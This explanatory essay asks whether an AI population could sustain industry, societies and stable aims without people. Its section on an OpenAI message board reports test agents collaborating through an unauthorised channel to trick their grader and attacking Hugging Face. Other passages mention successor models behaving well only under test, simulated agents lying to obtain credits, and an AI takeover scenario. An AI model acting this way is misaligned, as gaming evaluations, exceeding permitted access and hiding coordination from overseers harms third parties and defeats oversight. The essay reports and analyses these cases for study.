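Most of Binder's results are well above the 30% threshold. His rate of 0.59 a year, for factories working around the clock with construction delays, means that output grows by 80% in a year. With today's working hours and household consumption, it grows by 26%. However, Binder measures physical output, while Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold refers to gross domestic product. GDP values goods at their prices, so a large increase in cheap machinery might add less to it than the physical quantities suggest.

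These estimates all assume full automation, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Binder argues that economists who predict only slightly faster growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He accepts that they may be right, but says that would be "a claim about technology rather than economics". *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) similarly argues that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

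### Chips, slow adoption and regulation

Chip production might hold back growth even if robots could do all the work. Chip factories take years to build and bring into service, and their equipment comes from very few suppliers. Binder doubts that chip factories would be the bottleneck, because they would make up so little of the economy's capital. An industry with long delays can start building earlier and keep more factories under construction. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, money tied up for two years before a chip factory opens could have grown to 3.3 times as much elsewhere. That is expensive, but affordable because the industry uses about 1% of all investment.

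This reply works better for steady growth than for the first few doublings, since nobody can start building early enough to meet a sudden increase in demand. Binder also acknowledges that he has not studied chips in detail, and that his tables could hide a bottleneck within a larger industry. Chips matter more to an AI population than their share of output suggests, because an economy with ten times as much steel but no more chips could not run ten times as many AI copies at the same efficiency.

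Companies may also be slow to adopt AI and robots, even when the technology works. Binder thinks this would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or railways did, because hiring one would be more like taking on a skilled employee than rebuilding a city around a new machine. That seems right for office work, but mines and power grids have to replace a lot of equipment. A delay of a few years would also matter a great deal to Cotra's test, which counts only what is already in place.

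Binder thinks governments would struggle to prevent the explosion, since an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and would make its owners enormously rich. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States alone banned them, China would end up with a far larger industrial base. His argument is weakest early in the explosion, because a few governments acting together could decide who gets the most advanced lithography machines as long as ASML makes all of them. Their control would weaken once automated industry could make such machines itself.

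### When some tasks still need people

Jones and Tonetti, two economists who study automation, describe an economy held back by the tasks that slowly improving human labour performs. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that people must do a share *h* of the work and machines do the rest *s* times as fast. With the same number of people, total production can rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}.$$

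If people still do 5% of the work and machines do the rest ten times as fast, production rises 6.9-fold. It can't rise more than 20-fold, however fast the machines become.

Binder expects engineers to automate the remaining tasks before production reaches this limit. Extending his transition model suggests they would have roughly six to nine years. He also points out that only some of these tasks limit production. Doctors, lawyers and babysitters could remain human without slowing the production of steel or machine tools, although their services would grow expensive and hold down GDP.

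His argument assumes that people who lose other jobs can do the remaining tasks. A redundant lorry driver could carry boxes for a robot, especially with an AI giving instructions, but would find it much harder to replace an experienced engineer in a chip factory. If the last 5% of tasks needed rare skills, the economy might run short of qualified people long before production had grown 20-fold.

A country could be in the middle of an industrial explosion and still fail Cotra's test, because its machines could still need people for a few tasks. Suppose that people do one task in twenty in the one-industry economy. While they are alive, the economy can double every 11 months, a growth rate of 0.73 a year. If they all die and the machines cannot learn those tasks in time, production stops and the equipment keeps wearing out. The growth rate falls to −0.1 a year, and half the equipment is gone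 in about seven years.

An AI population could also pass the test without growing explosively, since it needs only a growth rate above zero. In the one-industry example, the equipment needed for each unit of output could increase eightfold before growth stopped. Similarly, Binder's economy would still double about every four years if all mining and drilling needed 20 times as much capital. An AI population could therefore survive with slow factories, poor ores and expensive power, as long as its machines could do every essential job.

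## Do groups of AI agents form societies?

Millions of AI agents competing for the same chips would need a way to decide which of them repaired the grid, which designed robots and which got computing time. Human societies do this through jobs, customs, laws and markets. Researchers have put AI agents in groups to see whether they develop anything similar.

A group of agents would count as a society, in the sense that matters here, if it met four conditions:

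- its members did different jobs and relied on one another's work
- newcomers adopted its norms, or shared rules of behaviour
- its institutions, such as a court or a currency, outlasted the members that set them up
- exchange between members kept the group going.

A group can appear to meet these conditions because its agents are repeating patterns from the human writing in their training data, or because people assigned the roles and goals. The group may also last only until its operators stop paying for the computers.

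### Villages in Minecraft

The company Altera ran some of the best-known early experiments in the video game Minecraft. *Project Sid* (2024) describes one in which 30 agents with identical personalities spent 20 minutes in a village, all with the goal of creating an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent set itself a new goal, based partly on what it thought the others were doing. The agents settled into fairly lasting roles, such as farmer, miner, guard and blacksmith, and mostly acted accordingly. Farmers gathered seeds, for example, while guards made fences.

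In another experiment, a law required 25 agents to put about 20% of their possessions into a community chest, and they complied. Three other agents campaigned for or against taxes before a vote. After one anti-tax campaign, the required rate fell to 5–10% and payments fell to 9%. When Altera kept the law fixed regardless of the agents' views, payments stayed the same.

Training on human writing cannot explain all of this behaviour. When Altera removed the software that helped agents keep track of one another, agents using the same language model no longer formed stable roles. But people had supplied much of the society, including the villagers' goal, the tax law, the voting system and a special agent to run the election. In a simulation with 500 agents, Altera told 20 "priests" to spread Pastafarianism, a joke religion, and counted any agent that said "pasta" as at least an indirect convert.

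Altera acknowledged that its agents lacked drives such as survival and curiosity, and that they could not show how democracy or money might arise from nothing, because their models had already learned about both. The agents were also not very good at Minecraft, though this is less of a limit now. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that agents running a recent Google model have beaten the game.

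### Agreeing on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a simpler experiment, which tested whether groups of 24 agents could develop a norm that nobody had given them. The software repeatedly picked two agents at random and prompted each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its last five games and was not told that it belonged to a larger group.

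With three of the four language models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about the 15th round. The oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as groups of 24.

The groups also favoured particular letters even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with only two letters, M and Q, agents with one particular history of failed games chose M 85% of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, agents chose Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this built up over many games until the group settled on one letter. A large enough minority that always used the other letter could overturn the convention.

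In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) suspected that the agents were reproducing textbook results. When they described the game to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. They also objected that the simulation's rules made agents likely to reuse the last letter that had matched.

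In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues wrote that, from each model's perspective, it was playing against one partner. If every pair had stuck to its own first success, they argued, the group would never have agreed. Knowledge of the game also doesn't explain why a minority could overturn a convention, or why groups running Llama 3.1 sometimes switched letters without a minority pushing them.

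This is a good reply, because an agent could learn from a textbook that it should coordinate, but not which letter its group would end up using. Still, the norm is very modest. The researchers designed the game and its rewards, no agent's survival depended on the result, and each group disappeared when its run ended.

### Fifteen days in five worlds

Longer experiments can test whether a group holds together. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Four towns each used a different language model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The agents had to maintain their energy or shut down permanently. They could pass credits to one another, write new laws, and create or remove members by vote.

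| Model in the town | Agents left after 15 days | New articles in the constitution | Credits given to other agents, per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 1.40 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 15 | 4.44 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | – |

The Grok town lost all its agents within four days, amid violence and arson. The Gemini agents survived despite committing crimes throughout. The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they voted in favour 98% of the time, and 18 times an agent begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none. These figures come from one run of each town, though Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs followed the same general course.

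The operators had given every agent a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and every town the same constitution and voting system, but they did not determine how the agents would use them. All four models presumably also learned from similar human writing, so the differences between the towns are probably due in large part to how each company trained its model.

The agents may also have influenced one another. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues think that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. If so, a norm was shaping their behaviour, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, so the difference could be partly chance.

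No newcomers arrived, so nobody could find out whether they would adopt the norms. The mixed town approved a new member called Lux and prepared a welcome protocol and a letter for it, but Lux never appeared.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) examines exchange more directly. Its agents also needed energy to keep running, and they produced goods, traded and gave one another temporary support without explicit economic instructions. The paper attributes this behaviour to scarcity rather than imitation of people. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such agents start with background knowledge of the world, which agents in older simulations lacked. *The Energy Society* (2026) notes that the agents can imitate people because their training data contains so much human behaviour. Both explanations could be right, because scarcity could give the agents a reason to trade even if they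 learned how from human writing.

### How much of Moltbook was people?

Moltbook, a discussion site meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Over 150,000 agents registered within three days, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the eventual total at over two million. Agents appeared to found a religion about crustaceans and to publish manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

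Moltbook's agent count was misleading. A security company found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time, an average of 88 agents each. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), Moltbook also did little or nothing to check whether a person or an agent was operating an account.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. The agents' software typically woke them every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation,

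$$c=\frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}},$$

and treated agents with *c* below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Over 14 days, 9,838 agents posted often enough to classify. About 15% were autonomous by this measure, 55% were human-influenced and 30% fell in between.

The autonomous share is probably too low, because an agent with no human help could easily land in the middle group. If an agent posts at random with probability *q* each time it wakes, *c* is √(1 − *q*), which is 0.71 if it posts half the time and 0.95 if it posts one time in ten. Random posting of this kind cannot raise *c* above 1, so a higher score needs another cause, such as a person or a technical fault. Li found some evidence that people were the cause when the site shut down for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents. Nearly 88% of the agents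 that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, well above the usual share.

Li also traced the origins of six of the topics that had attracted the most attention. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts that showed signs of human involvement, Moltbook's design had encouraged the fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

There was little conversation even among the agents. Almost 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and four accounts wrote 32% of all comments until the site intervened. Autonomous agents returned one another's comments far less often than people do on social networks. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) mentions studies that found human-like patterns in the distribution of activity and popularity, but a few posts can attract most of the votes even if the voters have no lasting relationships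 with one another.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that Moltbook was either a thin imitation of human behaviour online or a kind of social life very different from ours. The first seems more likely, because about three-quarters of the agents that at first seemed autonomous later disappeared from Li's data. Moltbook also depended on people to run it and pay for the agents. Meta bought it in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

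### The OpenAI message board

The strongest evidence of a society among AI agents comes from an unplanned incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them began using an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, or nearly 60 per agent. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

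Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they shared the aim of tricking the program that they believed would score their work. The attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

The agents divided the work without anyone telling them to. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of theirs to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. Other agents recruited volunteers, and during the attack many specialised in particular "lanes" of work.

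They also developed rules for sharing equipment, using words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner". In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not reply. Another agent checked what the team had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, received no veto and replaced the file. The owner later thanked it. But the rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered.

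Some practices spread from one agent to another. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, when the main list had become too crowded, another agent seems to have invented the mailbox independently. This one received messages, and a third agent deliberately copied what it called "this new convention". On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 had published signing keys by the end of the day, and a later group of agents found the board and adopted the practice too.

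People had still created the conditions for this behaviour. They had set the tasks, and an OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased model, which makes agreement easier because copies tend to have the same ideas. Human software teams also use file owners, vetoes and digital signatures, so the agents had plenty of examples to draw on. Wijk and colleagues also warn that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and that those agents may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated.

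The group could not keep itself running. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once, and activity fell sharply. Something outside the group probably shut them down. But shutting down one group did not prevent another from forming. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and within two days of the tests restarting, new agents had built the one that Wijk and colleagues studied.

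### Borrowed customs

It would be unfair to dismiss these groups just because they borrowed their customs from people, since human societies also inherit most of theirs. Few people who use money or vote in elections helped invent either, and theories of cultural evolution explain how behaviour spreads by imitation, communication and education. Barrie and Törnberg acknowledge that people also learn from research about themselves. Economics students, for example, are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games.

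In an AI population without people, whether a custom worked would matter more than where it came from. Some human customs would suit AI agents badly. For example, giving each member one vote makes little sense if a member can make a thousand copies of itself overnight. The agents would therefore have to choose which inherited customs to use and adapt them. The OpenAI agents did this on a small scale when they introduced mailboxes to deal with crowding and signatures to deal with impersonation.

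### Could a group pay its own way?

The OpenAI agents came closest to meeting the four conditions.

| Group | Division of labour | Newcomers adopt norms | Institutions outlast members | Exchange sustains the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Sid | Yes, for 20 minutes | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Letter-choosing game | No | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Emergence World | Partly, with assigned roles | No newcomers | Partly, in the mixed town | Only inside the simulation, if at all |
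| Moltbook | Little sign of it | Unclear | No clear case | No |
| OpenAI message board | Yes, for several days | Yes | Briefly | No |

Even the successful simulations were short. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) observes that most simulations study short-term coordination or exchange between pairs of agents, so researchers know little about how agents would divide labour over long periods.

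None of these groups supported itself economically. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines a self-funding agent as one whose expected revenue at least covers its operating costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]\ \ge\ C_{\text{op}}.$$

The costs include model use, computer rental, tools, transaction fees and work wasted on failed attempts. Payments between members of a group cancel out, because one agent's income is another's expense. If ten agents each need $20 of computing a day, together they must earn $200 a day from outsiders, however much they trade among themselves. The credits in Emergence World could not cover such costs, since they had value only inside the simulation. The AI-run shops that Andon Labs tested had real customers, but each was a single business that relied on people.

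A group that covered its costs would still be vulnerable. *Self-Sovereign Agent* points out that an agent with plenty of money stops working if someone shuts down the computer or account it runs on. Money would also be useless in Cotra's test, because nobody would be left to sell the group electricity or chips.

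## Could AI systems keep their knowledge and aims without people?

Nearly all of a language model's knowledge originally came from human writing, and people still choose the data for retraining it. An AI population without people would have to train new models on material from older ones for as long as it lasted. It would also need the new models to keep pursuing the aims that held the population together.

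### Refitting a bell curve

The main threat to the population's knowledge is model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A bell curve is about the simplest model that can collapse. This can happen if we draw 100 random numbers from the curve, fit a new curve to them, and keep repeating the process with each new curve.

The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, a measure of how spread out the numbers are, because it measures their spread around the sample's own average and not the true one. With *n* numbers in each sample, the expected variance after *t* generations is

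$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2.$$

When *n* is 100, the expected variance falls by 1% a generation, to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations. A few runs keep a wide curve by chance and pull up the average, but the median run keeps only about 13% of its original variance.

Statisticians can remove the bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, and the variance averaged across runs then doesn't fall. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance in each run still shrinks towards zero, because chance errors accumulate and no new measurements correct them.

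The number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, *n*, so the process is slow if the samples are large. Suresh and colleagues also calculated how quickly a simple model of word frequencies loses a word. If the word appears λ times in the original data, the chance that it survives *k* generations is at least 1 − *e*<sup>−λ/*k*</sup>. A word that appears 1,000 times is therefore almost certain to survive 100 generations, but for a word that appears once, the formula guarantees only a 1% chance. In a power station's records, the equivalent of the rare word might be a fault that has happened once in thirty years.

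### Keeping the original data

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in a small language model, OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and repeated this. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. It started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. Later generations also produced some text that the original model would never have produced. But when each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

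In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that most studies of collapse throw away the old data at each step, which developers have no reason to do. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the models got worse. When they added the output to all the earlier data, the models stayed as good or improved slightly.

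They also proved that error stays bounded in a simple linear model. If new data replace the old, the error after *n* generations is *n* times that of the first. If data accumulate, it is at most

$$1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\cdots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

times that of the first, however many generations follow. Having more data is not enough by itself. In a third version, each generation trains on an ever larger set that contains no original data, and the error still grows without limit, though only to about five times the first generation's after 100 generations.

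GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so the fixed set of good data that prevented collapse did not have to come from people. An AI population would inherit an enormous archive of human writing and could store it cheaply, so it need not lose what people already knew. But keeping the original data does not always protect models completely. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image experiment, error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and the models stopped drawing details such as glasses.

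*Position* (2025) argues that researchers use "model collapse" to mean several different things, and calculates that total collapse would take so long in one simple model that it poses "virtually no present threat". A collapse that slow could still matter to a population that is supposed to last indefinitely. The archive would also go out of date, because it would contain nothing about ores that people never mined or machines they never built. The population would have to learn about those for itself.

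### New knowledge needs a check

Since 2025, researchers have studied more closely what happens when something checks new data before a model learns from it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on only 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without a check, the digits became unrecognisable. When an outside verifier rejected the bad ones, the generator improved until its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures.

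The improvement came from information in the verifier. Yi and colleagues prove, again for a simple linear model, that repeated retraining moves the model towards the values built into the verifier. If those values are slightly wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse.

The verifier's independence also matters. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained programming models on their own programs and compared ways of choosing which programs to keep. Every method left the models worse than at the start. Outside checks, such as whether a program compiles, kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. When a model scored its own programs, the scores rose while the programs became less correct. Most of these experiments used a model with 1.1 billion weights, which is tiny by today's standards. A program can also compile and still do the wrong thing,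 so checking whether the programs gave the right answers might have worked much better.

An AI population could therefore do without new human writing if it had another source of facts outside its own models. Games were an early example, because their rules determine who wins. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

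Proof checkers do the same for mathematics. Lean, the best known, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. An AI can generate millions of attempts and learn from those that pass. Tests do something similar for code by running it on problems with known answers. Both are slow ways to learn about very hard problems, because a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only about a hundredth of a bit on average if one attempt in a thousand passes.

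The largest recent example is from October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI says the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended, or whether it was worth proving.

Laboratory results are harder to credit to AI alone. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). But a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Whoever deserves the credit, this is weak evidence that AI could have done the research without people.

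Even so, physical experiments are probably the most important source of new knowledge for a self-sufficient AI population, because its industry would constantly produce results. Tests would show whether a chip works or what voltage a generator delivers, even when the results differ from a model's predictions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that collapse tends to occur when training includes too little natural data. Measurements of the world are natural data, just as human writing is. Model collapse is therefore a weaker objection to an AI population that runs mines and factories than to a chatbot that learns only from other chatbots.

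### Where no automatic checker exists

Real measurements can be wrong too. If every thermometer in a chemical plant reads two degrees too high, each new model trained on the readings will learn the wrong temperatures. Engineers find such faults by comparing different kinds of instruments, and AI systems could do the same.

Judgements are harder to check. No program today can determine whether a new rule for sharing chips will cause trouble or whether an explanation is illuminating. Yi and colleagues note that many important kinds of training lack a reliable score. People currently make some of these judgements, as METR's staff did when they assessed AI-designed evaluations.

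Some answers become clear only later, and a population of AI systems that survived its mistakes could learn from them. But no experiment can show what the population ought to want. If its aims changed, later systems might see nothing wrong with the change.

### Storing an aim

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This could lead to lock-in, a state in which institutions or aims persist for a very long time because nothing can change them.

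Human institutions change partly because their founders die. Judges who never met the people who wrote a constitution have to work out what those people meant. But an institution made of digital minds could store an exact copy of the AI system whose aims it wanted to keep, and run that copy again whenever a question came up. It could also ask the original to examine every proposed successor.

The stored copy has to stay exact, and error correction can ensure this. Suppose the institution keeps three copies, and each has one chance in 1,000 of getting a particular bit wrong before the next check. If it goes by the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two copies fail. With *p* = 0.001, the chance of this is

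$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3\approx 3\times 10^{-6},$$

or about three in a million. At each check the institution overwrites the odd copy with the majority version, so errors do not build up. A large model may contain a trillion bits, which would still leave about three million of them wrong, but further copies reduce the number very quickly.

| Copies | Chance that the majority gets a bit wrong | Wrong bits in a trillion |
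|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 3 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 35 |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | 0.1 |

Real storage has an error rate far below one in 1,000, and engineers have error-correcting codes that take less space than nine full copies. Storing a model exactly for a very long time is therefore one of the easier parts of the plan, as long as someone or something keeps replacing the disks.

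### Checking the successors

A model whose weights are fixed keeps its aims but learns nothing new. It might be unable to run a chip factory designed a century after its training. Retraining would update its knowledge but might also change its aims, because the same weights hold both.

Finnveden and colleagues' answer is for the institution to check each successor against the original model. Requiring every model to stay within 1% of the original keeps small changes from adding up to more than that. If each model only had to stay within 1% of its predecessor, the changes could accumulate, and after a hundred generations the last model might be nothing like the first.

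Yi and colleagues' theorem gives this plan some support. Retraining under a fixed verifier pulls a model towards the verifier's beliefs, which limits its ability to learn something new but would help an institution preserve an aim. Song and colleagues' experiment suggests what would go wrong if the verifier changed along with the models it was checking.

Comparing models is harder than the mathematics suggests, because nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its weights. The original would have to judge a successor by its behaviour, and the successor might behave well only when it recognised a test. The successor might also do work too advanced for the original to follow. In addition, the original might not have clear aims for situations it never considered. For example, a system trained to share electricity fairly among data centres might have no settled view about whether a thousand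 copies of one agent deserve a thousand shares, and an exact copy of that system would be just as uncertain.

### Rivals and variants

The Scientific American essay that imagined two rival AI-run countries also argues that evolution would act on machines that redesign themselves, as it does on living things. If so, aims that helped a system multiply would spread, whatever the founders wanted.

Even a small advantage in copying would be enough for a variant aim to spread. Suppose one AI system in a million has an aim that makes it copy itself 1% faster in each generation. Its descendants would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. That many human generations would take tens of thousands of years, but software that copied itself once a day and had enough chips to run on might need only a few years.

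Selection needs variation, however, and an institution that copied its members exactly and deleted any that differed would have very little of it. But the institution could do this only to its own members. If a rival group allowed faster copying, the institution would have to stop the rival, copy as quickly or fall behind. Finnveden and colleagues' argument therefore relies on a dominant institution, one that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and that can defend itself.

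Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, regards lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says that it lacked a detailed technical report. The later work by Finnveden and colleagues supplies much of the technical argument, but it cannot establish that rival powers would agree to create such an institution, or that one of them would win.

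Rivals might also fight. Error correction works well against random damage, but an enemy can choose what to damage. If a system keeps three copies and goes with the majority, anyone who gains control of two can make it overwrite the only correct copy.

### Faults that every copy shares

The calculation for three copies assumes that they fail independently. If one error in a hundred instead hits all the copies at once, the chance of a wrong result rises from 3 in a million to about 13 in a million, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 10 in a million.

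Computers that run the same software often share its faults. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Without people, AI systems would need robots to make such repairs, and they would be in serious trouble if the fault had also stopped the robots.

Voting can't correct a shared mistake in reasoning either. If a model misunderstands its instructions, its copies will misunderstand them in the same way and vote for the same error. Using different models would help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) makes a similar case for preserving knowledge, as its title indicates. But different models would be harder to keep to one set of aims, since each might interpret them differently. An AI civilisation would therefore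 have to trade off resilience against stable aims.

An AI civilisation could reduce the conflict by separating the two jobs. For instance, it might use many kinds of model to run its industry and a few identical, well-guarded originals to settle questions about aims, though the originals would still share the same blind spots.

### Storms, scarcity and long odds

Cotra lists geomagnetic storms among the dangers an AI population might have to prepare for. These storms would threaten its industry more than its stored data, since files can survive a power cut. In March 1989 a storm left about six million people in Quebec without power for some nine hours. A much stronger storm could destroy large transformers, and a population without spares would need working factories to make more. The population would probably have some warning, because the eruptions that cause the worst storms usually take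 most of a day or longer to reach the Earth. That would be enough time to disconnect equipment but not to build replacements.

Very long survival requires very low risk. If some disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of ending a civilisation in any given century, the chance that it lasts a million years is

$$0.9999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.37.$$

To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an AI civilisation would have to reduce the total risk from storms, wars, asteroids, software faults and everything else to about one in 100,000 per century. Nobody has experience of running an industry that safely. The civilisation would have to keep learning about new dangers throughout, so even if it kept its aims fixed, it could not keep its knowledge fixed too.

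Resource limits make it harder for AI systems to keep their aims without people. A population that aimed only to multiply would eventually run short of energy or materials on Earth, and its members would have good reasons to fight over what was left. Moving into space would relieve the shortage and protect against disasters on one planet, but it would weaken central control. A signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun, so a colony there would have to decide most questions alone. The original institution could notice a change in the colony's aims too late to correct it.

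### Garrett's short-lived civilisations

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett suspects that few civilisations get that far. Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and he suggests this is because every technological civilisation develops AI long before it can live on several planets, and AI then destroys it. Rival groups might hand over their weapons to AI systems, which could escalate a conflict faster than anyone intended and start a nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its machines.

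Garrett estimates that a civilisation sends out detectable radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. In an article for The Conversation, he gives a figure of less than 100 years, which is roughly the time between 1960, when people could first send and receive signals between the stars, and his expected date for superintelligence, 2040. He then uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by a series of fractions and by *L*, the number of years for which a civilisation can be detected. He sets the astronomical terms at 0.1 a year and the biological and social ones at another 0.1, so the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is

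$$N\approx 0.1\times 0.1\times L=0.01\,L.$$

When *L* is 100 to 200 years, *N* is one or two, which would explain the silence.

The calculation shows that a short lifetime is consistent with the silence, but other explanations fit just as well. Garrett admits that the second 0.1 is very optimistic and that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If that value were one in a million, civilisations could last ten million years and the galaxy would still have only one at a time. His estimate of a civilisation's lifetime also comes from one planet's history and a forecast, not from any observed civilisation that ended.

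Machines pose another problem for Garrett's account. He finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need its makers, and suggests that it could kill them with an engineered virus. But an AI that no longer needed its makers would outlive them, and he agrees that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel. To explain why we have detected no other civilisations, he needs the machines to die as well, stay at home, or be very hard to detect. A successful AI takeover would not explain this on its own, though a nuclear war before the machines became self-sufficient would.

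*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) similarly argues that once a civilisation has industry that runs without people, it is hard to see why it would not send out at least quiet probes, archives or the beginnings of new industry. It also rejects a suggestion by another writer, Popov, that people explore space largely for prestige and so a rational AI would have no reason to expand. Whether expansion is rational depends on what the AI wants, and one that wanted to preserve its knowledge would have a good reason to keep a copy somewhere else.

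## Should a forecast rest on today's abilities or on trends?

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She thought that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably go on growing for centuries. In their interview, Lee put the chance of such a population within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he saw a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

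The two forecasts differ most over the next couple of decades. If the chance is the same every year, Cotra's ten-year forecast works out at about 7% a year. Lee's works out at no more than 0.5% a year for the first 20 years, and would then have to rise to about 2% a year to give an even chance by year 50. His forecast implies that something essential is missing and will probably stay missing for a long time.

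In a separate set of predictions, Cotra gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. AI systems would first have to become better than the leading human experts in every field, probably by automating their own research around the middle of the year. They would then need extraordinary intelligence to work out how to run all the necessary industry with little more than the 10,000 or so humanoid robots that manufacturers were making and any other machines they could adapt.

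### Has the robot trend started?

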